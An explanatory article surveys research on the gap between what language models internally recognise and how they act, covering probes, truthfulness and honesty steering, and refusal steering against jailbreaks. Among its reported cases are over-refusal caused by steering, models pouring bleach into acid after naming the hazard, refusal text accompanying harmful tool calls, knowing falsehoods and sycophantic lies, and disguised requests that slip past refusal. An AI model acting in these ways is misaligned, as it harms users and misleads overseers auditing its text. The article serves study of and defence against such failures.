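# Using a language model's own latent recognition to correct its behavior

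## What does it mean for a language model to recognise a problem and not act on it?

A language model sometimes gives an answer that ignores a problem it can identify when tested another way. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. Several families of methods try to narrow the gap by using information the model already has.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and it answers 500 milligrams every four hours, a dangerous overdose. In a new conversation, someone asks the same model whether that dose is safe for a child of that weight, and it says no and describes the risk to the liver. The second question is easier because it supplies the dose and only asks whether it is safe, but the model clearly had the relevant knowledge. It needs a way to use that knowledge in its first answer, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge would need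 new training data or a reference to consult.

### Where recognition shows

Evidence that a model recognised a problem can come from its answer to a separate question, as in the dosing case, from its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its final answer), or from its activations (the numbers it computes internally).

The simplest test is to ask the model about the problem separately from the task. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a mix of tasks, some of which needed an outside tool, such as a live weather service. They asked each model which tools a task required, and in a separate run they let it do the task and recorded which tools it called. Where tools were essential, the standard version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7% on naming them and 57.3% on using them. The version that reasons before answering scored 97.7% and 97.2%, so reasoning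 nearly closed the gap. Reasoning helped much less on tasks that needed no tool. On those tasks, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged that it needed no tool, but called one anyway when doing the task, 42% of the time.

A model can recognise a hazard in its chain of thought and still take the hazardous action a few lines later. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six current models that controlled a robot, or advised on controlling one, in scenes where following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid in a simulator, wrote that the mixture generates chlorine gas, resolved to mention this in its final report, and poured. The problem varies widely across models. In the simulator, Qwen3.8-27B took the hazardous action in 90% of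 episodes, while GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% in every setting. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence, because a written trace does not always reflect the computation that produced the action. The evidence was also incomplete, since Alt had full traces for the open models, summaries for Claude Fable 5.2 and very little for the GPT models.

Sometimes a model tells the user it objects to a request and carries out the harmful act anyway. *Lumen-bench* (2026) covers 16,822 cases in which a model responded to a harmful request with a substantive tool call. In 8.57% of them, the accompanying text contained a refusal or an ethical objection, so anyone who audited only the text would have counted those cases as safe. For Llama-4-Scout, the share was about half.

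### Reading a property from activations

The third place needs more explanation. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, a list of numbers that often runs to thousands of entries. These vectors are the activations. The running vector at each token, to which every layer adds its result, is the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) writes one layer as two additions:

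x′ = x + a, then x_next = x′ + m

Here x is the vector that enters the layer. The attention module adds a, which carries information from other tokens, and a small network called the MLP adds m, which it computes from the current token's own vector. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information from an early layer can survive to the end even if no later layer uses it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from these vectors. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples without changing the model. Alain and Bengio gave probes their name in 2017, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The survey also warns that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that no weighted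 sum can pick out.

The weights of a probe define a direction in activation space along which the probed property varies. A common way to find such a direction without training a classifier is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the direction at a given layer and token position is r = μ − ν, where μ is the mean activation over harmful prompts and ν is the mean over harmless ones.

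Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). We score a prompt by multiplying its activation by the unit vector entry by entry and adding the results. The harmful prompts score 6.2 and 6.6, and the harmless ones score 1.2 and 1.6. The point halfway between the two means scores 3.9, which is a natural threshold. A new prompt with activation (4, 2) scores 4.0, just on the harmful side.

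The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. If three harmful test prompts score 6, 5 and 2 and two harmless ones score 3 and 1, the detector orders five of the six harmful-harmless pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), directions in the models' activations detected harmful intent with a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 fairly small open models, using only 100 labelled examples per class. They did equally well on copies of the models with the refusal mechanism removed, so harmful intent was still detectable in models that no longer refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds a similar gap in ordinary models.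 For prompts in less widely used languages, the activations separate harmful from harmless requests, but this separation does not lead to refusals.

A high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is, though. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the same directions caught 79.7% of harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 requests such a detector catches about 80 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 999 harmless ones. Any correction applied to every flagged request will therefore mostly affect harmless ones.

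### What a probe leaves open

A good probe shows that information can be read out of a model, but not that the model uses it. Early work largely assumed that it does, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. Activations may hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later computation uses.

Researchers can intervene on a model's activations to test whether it uses the information a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized Google model, with a probe that distinguishes true from false statements. It splits the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many separate features. Deleting features that contributed to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped the output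 up to 27% of the time. Deleting an equal number that contributed only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random features. Much of what the probe relied on therefore had little effect on the model's output.

If only a probe can find a piece of information in a model, it is unclear whether the model "knows" it. One objection is that the probe may have found a poor copy of the representation that governs the action, in which case a failed intervention shows a bad probe rather than a gap between recognising and acting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) replies that if the model contains an accurate, accessible estimate and the governing representation fails to use it, that failure is itself a form of the gap. This seems right as a matter of definition, but it is little help in fixing the output, since pushing on the probe's direction may still do nothing.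 The direction can also depend heavily on how activations are pooled. In the harmful-intent work, two reasonable pooling methods at the same layer gave directions 73 degrees apart. In a clinical triage study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), the model's answers missed more than half of the hazards even though the probe was near-perfect.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied activations, answers to separate questions and reasoning together in one agent. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, move through a small text maze with a key and a locked door. Probes estimated the agent's beliefs about its situation, and a second model inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. They measured the gap as the value the agent lost by not taking the best action given its estimated beliefs. The gap was 0.467 when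 the agent had to act immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned. The probes read the agent's location less precisely after reasoning, so more precise beliefs about location do not explain the improvement. In three failures that the team examined with separate questions, the agent chose to walk in a blocked direction, then correctly reported that it was blocked. Editing the activations gave only limited control over the agent's actions.

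### A documented gap outside safety

The best-known measurement of the gap involves no danger at all. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward, and tries to collect as much as possible. The player must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A classic solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives each button the value

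average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of presses so far and n the number of presses of that button. The second term is large for buttons with few presses and infinite for untried ones. The player picks the highest value.

The team asked Gemma2 27B, a Google model, to write out this rule, compute the values and act on them, for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits. They counted the "knowing" as correct if the right button had the highest value in the model's own calculation, which happened in 87% of steps. (An appendix gives 89%, and the cells of the results matrix add up to 90%.) When the calculation was correct, the model chose the greedy action, the best among buttons it had already tried, 64% of the time, and the button with the highest calculated value only about 24% of the time.

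One printed transcript shows how this happens. After eleven presses of two buttons, the model calculated a value of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. The arithmetic was rough, but it correctly gave every untried button an infinite value. The model then declared green the highest and pressed it, explaining that green's value was "high enough to warrant another try". In this transcript, the error occurs in the written reasoning, where the model draws a conclusion that contradicts its own figures and then acts on it. In the 2026 conference version, Schmied and colleagues report similar results even when they explicitly told the model to prefer untried buttons and infinite values.

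They then tried reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and an action, the bandit returns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the share of available buttons that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 tried rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing an untried button raised this share further, from 50% to 70%. In a separate experiment on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75. However, in one comparison noted in the conference version, the 9-billion-parameter model did better without the training, perhaps because exploration lowers the total reward in a short game.

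Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap on the 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. Their figures support the weaker claim that training improves exploration and raises rewards. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a more direct measurement. On a three-button version of the test, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers turned correct reasoning into the correct action 50.3% of the time, against 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained agent therefore still failed to act on about half of its correct conclusions. Both models reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of steps, so the comparison rests on a small part of the data.

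### Four routes from recognition to output

Reinforcement learning on task rewards needs an environment that provides rewards. Methods that use the model's own recognition fall into four main groups.

Steering changes the model's activations during generation but not its weights. In the two-number example, adding r = (3, 4) to the harmless activation (2, 0) gives (5, 4), and the harmfulness score rises from 1.2 to 6.2. Later layers then receive a vector that resembles one from a harmful prompt. Whether the model refuses depends on how those layers use the vector, and harmfulness and refusal may have separate directions.

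In self-critique, the model drafts an answer, receives the draft back with a separate instruction to look for faults, and revises it. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information about whether the draft was right. The procedure requires no access to activations, so anyone who can send the model a message can use it.

A third approach trains the model on the internal signal, using a probe's score or some other reading of the model's internal state as the label or reward. The correction then needs no extra computation when the model answers, but the model also learns any flaws in the signal.

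The last approach works through the chain of thought. Developers write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave, and train the model to recall the relevant rules and reason over them before it answers. OpenAI calls this deliberative alignment. A model trained this way would ideally write out that the question concerns a child's medicine and check the dose before giving a figure, whereas the dosing model went straight to the figure.

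All four can spoil answers that were already right. A steered model may refuse a harmless request, which is known as over-refusal, and a model told to find faults may find one that does not exist. So the number of errors a method fixes means little without the number it introduces. Let a be the model's accuracy before the intervention, f the fix rate (the share of wrong outputs it makes right) and b the break rate (the share of right outputs it makes wrong). Accuracy then changes by

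(1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A method that fixes 30% of its errors and breaks 5% of its correct answers would repair 30 answers and ruin 45. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 88.5%, even though the fix rate is six times the break rate.

The same method would gain 12.5 points on a model that is right half the time. It breaks even at an accuracy of f/(f + b), here about 86%, and does net harm above that. A correction that helped a weak model can therefore hurt a stronger one even if f and b stay the same, so results from older models may not hold for current ones.

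The formula gives all errors equal weight, but in safety, errors are seldom equally bad. Each of the 30 repairs might prevent a dangerous dose, while each of the 45 breaks might be a needless refusal. In that case, the trade would be worth making if a dangerous dose were more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

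## Can steering along a truthfulness direction make answers more truthful?

In the experiment that made the idea popular, steering doubled one small model's score on a truthfulness test. Printed answers from a closely related model show that such a gain can include real corrections, refusals to answer, and old mistakes repeated in longer sentences that the automatic grader accepted.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) based their experiment in *Inference-Time Intervention* on a gap they found in LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. Probes on the model's activations scored about 40 percentage points higher at telling true answers from false ones than the model scored at giving true answers. This gap overstates the model's hidden knowledge, because judging an answer is easier than producing one, as in the dosing example. But if the model had some of that knowledge, pushing its activations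 toward the "true" side while it wrote might make its answers more truthful.

### How inference-time intervention works

The method acts on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. LLaMA-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. The vector a that the module adds to the residual stream is a sum over heads:

a = Σ Q_h z_h

Here z_h is the output of head h, and the matrix Q_h converts it to the size of the residual stream.

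To find which heads carry information about truth, Li and colleagues used *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?", that tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. They paired each question with each of its listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples. They ran every example through the model, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a separate linear probe for each head on four fifths of the examples. On the remaining fifth, many probes did no better than chance, while the best was 83.3% accurate.

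They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes. For each one they computed a direction θ_h, the unit vector that points from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones, and σ_h, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. At every token the model generates, the intervention changes the sum to

a = Σ Q_h (z_h + α σ_h θ_h)

with θ_h set to zero for all other heads. The number α sets the strength. After trying a range of values, the team settled on K = 48 and α = 15.

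Suppose one head's output has two numbers instead of 128, and its average is (5, 4) for true answers and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives θ = (0.8, 0.6). If the standard deviation along θ is 4, the push is 15 × 4 = 60 units, or (48, 36). An output of (2, 3) becomes (50, 39), and its score along θ rises from 3.4 to 63.4, far above the average true answer's score of 6.4.

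The push takes the head far outside its normal range. The model still works because each head contributes only a little to the residual stream. Even a push of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's score. Because the push is the same for every token and question, a developer can build it into the model's bias terms, which adds almost no computation.

### What it did to the answers

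TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, so "I have no comment" qualifies. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model can't score well by declining to answer. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers.

For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6% and the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna, another such version, went from 55.6% to 88.6% truthful, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Those figures imply that the share of its answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. As α increased, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, and its combined score rose and then fell.

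The method needs little data. Using 5% of the questions, or roughly 300 labelled answers, raised LLaMA-7B's share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, and adding more questions soon stopped helping. Putting sample questions with true answers into the prompt did slightly better than steering.

Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to three other question sets. Accuracy at picking the right answer rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects).

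An appendix prints LLaMA-7B's answers with and without steering. In eight of the 38 categories, which contain 132 questions, steering turned 41 of 88 false answers into true ones (47%) and 7 of 44 true answers into false ones (16%). One of those 7 was about which cigarettes doctors recommend. Without steering, the model answered that doctors recommend quitting, but with steering it answered that they recommend the least harmful brand.

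### Why the better detector can be the worse lever

Steering along the difference of averages worked much better than steering along the probe's own weights. On LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference of averages and to 34.8% with the probe weights, each at its best steering strength.

The two-number head shows why the classifier's direction differs from the line between the averages. Suppose that among answers of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. Under standard assumptions, a classifier weights each number by the difference in averages divided by the variance, which gives 4/16 = 0.25 for the first and 3/1 = 3 for the second. Its direction therefore runs almost entirely along the second number, 48 degrees away from the line between the averages. This is sensible for sorting answers, because the second number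 is more reliable, but steering along that direction barely changes the first number, where true and false answers differ most on average.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tested both kinds of direction by deriving them from simple statements about cities and using them to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, the difference of averages scored 0.77 and the probe weights scored 0.13. Both separated true statements from false ones about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the choice of direction may matter less in larger models.

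Noise makes the problem worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number by least squares. Along each of the main axes of variation in the activations, such a probe has the weight

w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between the activation and the target, v is the activation's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, an axis along which activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny chance correlation. The team trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, then copied the activation along the probe's direction from one person to another. With the unpenalised probe, the error in the model's predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe cut it to 7.1, although it read birth years less accurately. This was a test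 of birth years rather than truth, but the arithmetic is general.

### From truthful to honest

*Representation Engineering* (2023) targeted honesty rather than truthfulness. It calls a model truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it states what it believes, so an honest model can be wrong. It derived its steering directions by comparing a model's activations when prompted to answer truthfully and when prompted to answer untruthfully, rather than from labelled true and false answers.

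*Representation Engineering* concludes that LLaMA-2-Chat 70B often knowingly gives false answers, based on its results on MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The model scored 29.9% under the usual scoring, which takes the answer it assigns the highest probability. When the model was prompted to rate how truthful each answer was, its ratings identified the right one 59.2% of the time, and a truthfulness direction in its activations did so 66% to 70% of the time. "Knowingly" is a strong word, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its wording is, and popular myths are common. But the gap of nearly 30 points between the first two figures shows that the model had information the usual scoring missed.

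Steering recovered part of it. A fixed honesty vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new vector for each input, from the contrast between the two prompts, raised it to 54.0% but required more than three times the computation. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 points with the fixed vector and 17 with the per-input vectors. Much of the benefit of steering on this test therefore seems to depend on adapting the vector to each question.

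A gain on TruthfulQA is also weak evidence about honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures what a model believes separately from what it states under pressure to lie. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie when pressed.

### Steering only when the answer goes wrong

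Applying the same steering to every answer also changes answers that were already right. In *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025), inference-time intervention raised LLaMA-2-7B-chat's share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but lowered its share of informative answers from 99.5% to 80.6%. Since a non-answer counts as truthful, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative can have risen by only 8 to 14 points, depending on how much the two groups overlap. About half or more of the gain in truthfulness therefore came from uninformative answers.

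In their alternative, probes on 24 attention heads estimate, after each token, the probability that the answer has gone wrong. If that probability passes a threshold, the system deletes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering whose strength is proportional to the probability. With this method, 93.9% of answers were truthful and 85.8% were informative. The combined score was 80.6%, compared with 76.1% for constant steering.

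Without the step back, the combined score fell to 62.1%, below the 66.5% of the model with no steering. By the time a probe detects a false claim, the model has already written some of it, and steering at that point seems to do more harm than good. Scaling the strength to the size of the problem helped on multiple choice but not on open-ended answers, where a fixed strength, applied only when needed, scored 82.1%.

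*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* also steers only some tokens, those whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a classifier's boundary. It reports that this restores honesty with much less damage to the model's other abilities.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses an approach from control engineering. It sets a target score along the direction at each layer, measures the current score and pushes in proportion to the shortfall. In the two-number example, a target of 6.4 and a current score of 3.4 give a shortfall of 3 units, compared with the constant push of 60. The method also uses a linear approximation of each layer to estimate how a push at one layer will affect later layers.

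### Newer models and longer answers

The same work tested steering on models from 2024. In the truthfulness tests, inference-time intervention did not improve Gemma-2-2B's score and raised Llama-3-8B's by about 7 points, while the feedback method produced larger gains. In the tests on toxic text, inference-time intervention lowered the MMLU scores of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B by three to four points each, while the feedback method kept them within about a point of the original scores.

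Results may be uneven partly because "truth" is not a single direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others but was barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these together did well on each of them.

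That general direction worked poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along various directions on about a thousand factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more. A developer who picks the direction that detects the most kinds of falsehood may therefore make factual answers slightly worse.

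TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence long, while a deployed assistant often writes several paragraphs, with steering applied at every token. There is little direct evidence on truthfulness in answers that long, but related work suggests caution. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) steers explanations toward particular audiences, then splits them into single claims and checks these against Wikipedia. When the steering was too strong, the text became nonsense and the checker could not extract any claims from it. In *Fusion Steering* (2025), one model with a limit of 100 tokens got stuck repeating the digit 7, the token most strongly associated with the correct answer.

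All these experiments need access to activations, so they use open models. The newest models in the truthfulness tests here date from 2024, and it is still unknown how much steering would improve the truthfulness of the strongest models of late 2026.

### Hidden knowledge or just caution?

TruthfulQA measures whether a model resists popular misconceptions. A model can resist them by becoming more cautious in general, or by adopting the style of someone debunking a myth, without using any hidden knowledge.

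The printed LLaMA-7B answers support this objection. In one category, each question describes a lesser-known person, gives their first name and asks for the surname. For a venture capitalist called Steve, the right answer is Jurvetson. The grader marked eight answers in this category as false before steering and true after it, but none of the eight steered answers contains the right name. Five name the same wrong celebrity as the unsteered answer, in a longer sentence. For example, "Steve Jobs" became a statement that Jobs co-founded Apple and ran NeXT, which is accurate but about the wrong man. Two answers decline to name anyone, and one stops after "Jennifer". In another category, the grader marked as true the false claim that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart.

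The model may also have been following instructions more closely. The test's standard prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Gains were much smaller on multiple choice, where the model could not decline to answer. With directions from 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy went from 25.7% to 25.9%, while the share of its written answers that were truthful rose by 17.5 points. Alpaca gained 4 points on multiple choice and 34 on written answers.

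TruthfulQA's true answers can also be picked out by their wording. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the question hidden. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark team's reply, explained that many wrong options paraphrase one another, so a model that sees them all can pick the odd one out. The team released a version with one true and one false answer per question, but wording still gives away many of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The paper's project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A direction fitted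 to TruthfulQA answers, as in inference-time intervention, could easily point partly toward starting an answer with "No".

Steering seems to do more than make a model deny claims, imitate TruthfulQA's style or answer cautiously. Some corrections have specific content that a habit of saying no would not produce. Asked what happens if you place a mirror by your bed, the unsteered model answered that you will see a ghost, while the steered model answered that mirrors reflect light and do not affect sleep. *Representation Engineering* took its fixed honesty vector from a general instruction dataset, so the vector could not have been fitted to the style of TruthfulQA's answers. The gain on MMLU is also hard to attribute to caution, because the model had to choose an option.

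*The Geometry of Truth* provides the best reply, because its main datasets vary little in anything except truth. Directions derived from statements about cities changed the model's judgments about Spanish words, so they must capture something more general than debunking style. However, the statements are uncontroversial, so they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". TruthfulQA can, because its questions cover cases where the two differ, but style is a confound there. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 questions on which their six features barely beat chance. Steering results on that subset would be more useful than further gains on the full benchmark.

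On balance, activations do contain a direction that affects a model's judgments of true and false, but the doubling on TruthfulQA greatly overstates how much hidden knowledge steering brings out. The added caution still has some value, because it is better for a model to say it doesn't know the surname than to answer "Clinton".

### Why steering cannot supply a missing fact

A fixed steering vector adds the same numbers for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to a particular one. It can only change how later layers use what the model has already computed from the question. If nothing in the model connects the description of the venture capitalist to the name Jurvetson, steering can stop the model from answering "Steve Jobs", but the model will then give another wrong name or no name.

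Steering can have a small effect even when the model has some grasp of the answer. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, an average gain of 0.05 in log-probability multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. Odds of 0.98 to 1 become 1.03 to 1, which changes the preferred answer, but odds of 0.5 to 1 only reach 0.53 to 1. The measured effects were smallest where the model started out favoring the wrong answer and largest where it was already confident in the right one. The useful directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the probability of the right one unchanged.

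Vectors computed for each question can use more information, but the contrast vectors in *Representation Engineering* still come from the model's own processing, so they are limited by what it has learned. *Fusion Steering* avoids this limit by taking its activations from a run in which the model reads the correct answer and an explanation. In one example, this led the model to name Harvard University correctly. But the fact came from outside the model, and anyone who has the correct answer could put it in the prompt instead.

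## Can steering along a harmfulness direction turn recognition into refusal?

In open models, steering along a harmfulness direction turns many requests that the model recognises as harmful into refusals. The side effects are acceptable only if the system picks the right requests to steer, and even then the model fails to refuse some harmful ones. Refusal should be easier to achieve by steering than truthfulness, because steering cannot supply a fact the model lacks, and a model that has already recognised a request as harmful doesn't need another fact to decline it.

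### Two directions at two positions

Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. These are different tokens because chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's last word, such as a marker that closes the user's turn.

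At each position, they compared the model's mistakes with two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that it refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it wrongly refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last prompt token, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model refused them. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and, a few tokens later, the model's decision to refuse or answer.

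Each position gives a different direction. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular (roughly 84 degrees apart). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar value, 0.16, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not change it. For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction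 changed the answer to "No".

Judging by that last result, the refusal direction seems to favor words that usually express refusal, whatever the question. "No" is a false answer here, and a model that was declining would have said it couldn't help. The harmfulness direction instead changes the model's judgment of the request, and the model then refuses because of that judgment.

### Detecting disguised requests

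A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised so that the model will answer it. In the same experiments, jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but for some kinds of disguise the harmfulness signal remained strong, so the model was answering requests that it still represented internally as harmful.

Zhao and colleagues used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to flag unsafe content. On harmful requests that had used persuasion to get Qwen2 to answer, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On requests disguised in other ways, it did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better. It was also good at identifying harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and it kept working after the model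 was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

The detector still missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, and it should do worse on disguises that weaken the harmfulness signal. It also only raises a flag, so the system has to act on that flag, for instance by cutting off the answer or by steering. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model to couple the two directions.

### Steering only the requests that look harmful

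The simplest way to steer is to add the refusal direction to every prompt. Harmless prompts then get the same push as harmful ones, and the model refuses those too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, measured this on seven open models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Their alternative, known as CAST, steers only when the prompt's activations match a condition. Three of the models show the range of results:

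| Model | Prompts | No steering | Every prompt steered | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | Harmful refused | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% |
| | Harmless refused | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr Beta | Harmful refused | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| | Harmless refused | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | Harmful refused | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| | Harmless refused | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

When the team steered every prompt, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. With CAST, the model answered, though it first named the European Union, which is not a country.

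CAST uses two vectors. The behavior vector v pushes toward refusal, and the condition vector c represents harmful prompts. The team derived c from 4,050 generated harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of ordinary instructions. The method changes an activation h to

h′ = h + f α v

where α is the strength and f is either 1 or 0. To set f, CAST projects h onto c and takes the cosine similarity between h and that projection, which equals the absolute cosine of the angle between h and c. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, f is 1. (In practice, the team also squashed the projection with a tanh function.) A search over the training prompts picks the threshold, the layer and even the side of the threshold that counts as harmful. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. It checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and if the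 condition holds it adds αv at every token the model generates.

An operator can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions, or reverse the comparison so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. This worked better for topics clearly distinct from other topics, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

At the earlier rate of one harmful request in a thousand, Hermes 2 Pro with CAST would refuse about 22 more harmless requests for every additional harmful one it refused.

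### Matching the push to the prompt

CAST either applies its full push or does nothing. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, found that some disguised requests need a much stronger push than others, so they set the strength separately for each prompt:

h′ = h + λ_r v_r + λ_c v_c

The vector v_r pushes toward refusal and v_c toward compliance. Each strength λ is a linear function of the prompt's position p along a direction, λ = wp + b, and the team fits w and b to examples. Both directions start from harmful prompts that the model answered. The refusal direction runs to harmful prompts that it refused, which differ from the first group only in the model's behavior. The harmfulness direction runs to harmless prompts that it answered, which differ only in harmfulness.

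In the paper's formula, v_c is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the refusal direction. The push toward compliance therefore runs along the refusal direction, and harmfulness determines its strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal strength averaged 0.09 and compliance strength 0.22 for ordinary instructions, compared with 0.22 and 0.03 for one family of disguised requests.

Across seven kinds of disguised request, the attack success rate (the share answered harmfully) fell from 58.6% to 8.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 14.1% on Gemma-2-9B. On harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, Qwen's compliance fell from 95.0% to 91.1%, while Gemma's rose from 86.3% to 92.8%. Without the compliance push, Qwen complied with only 79.6% of these harmless requests.

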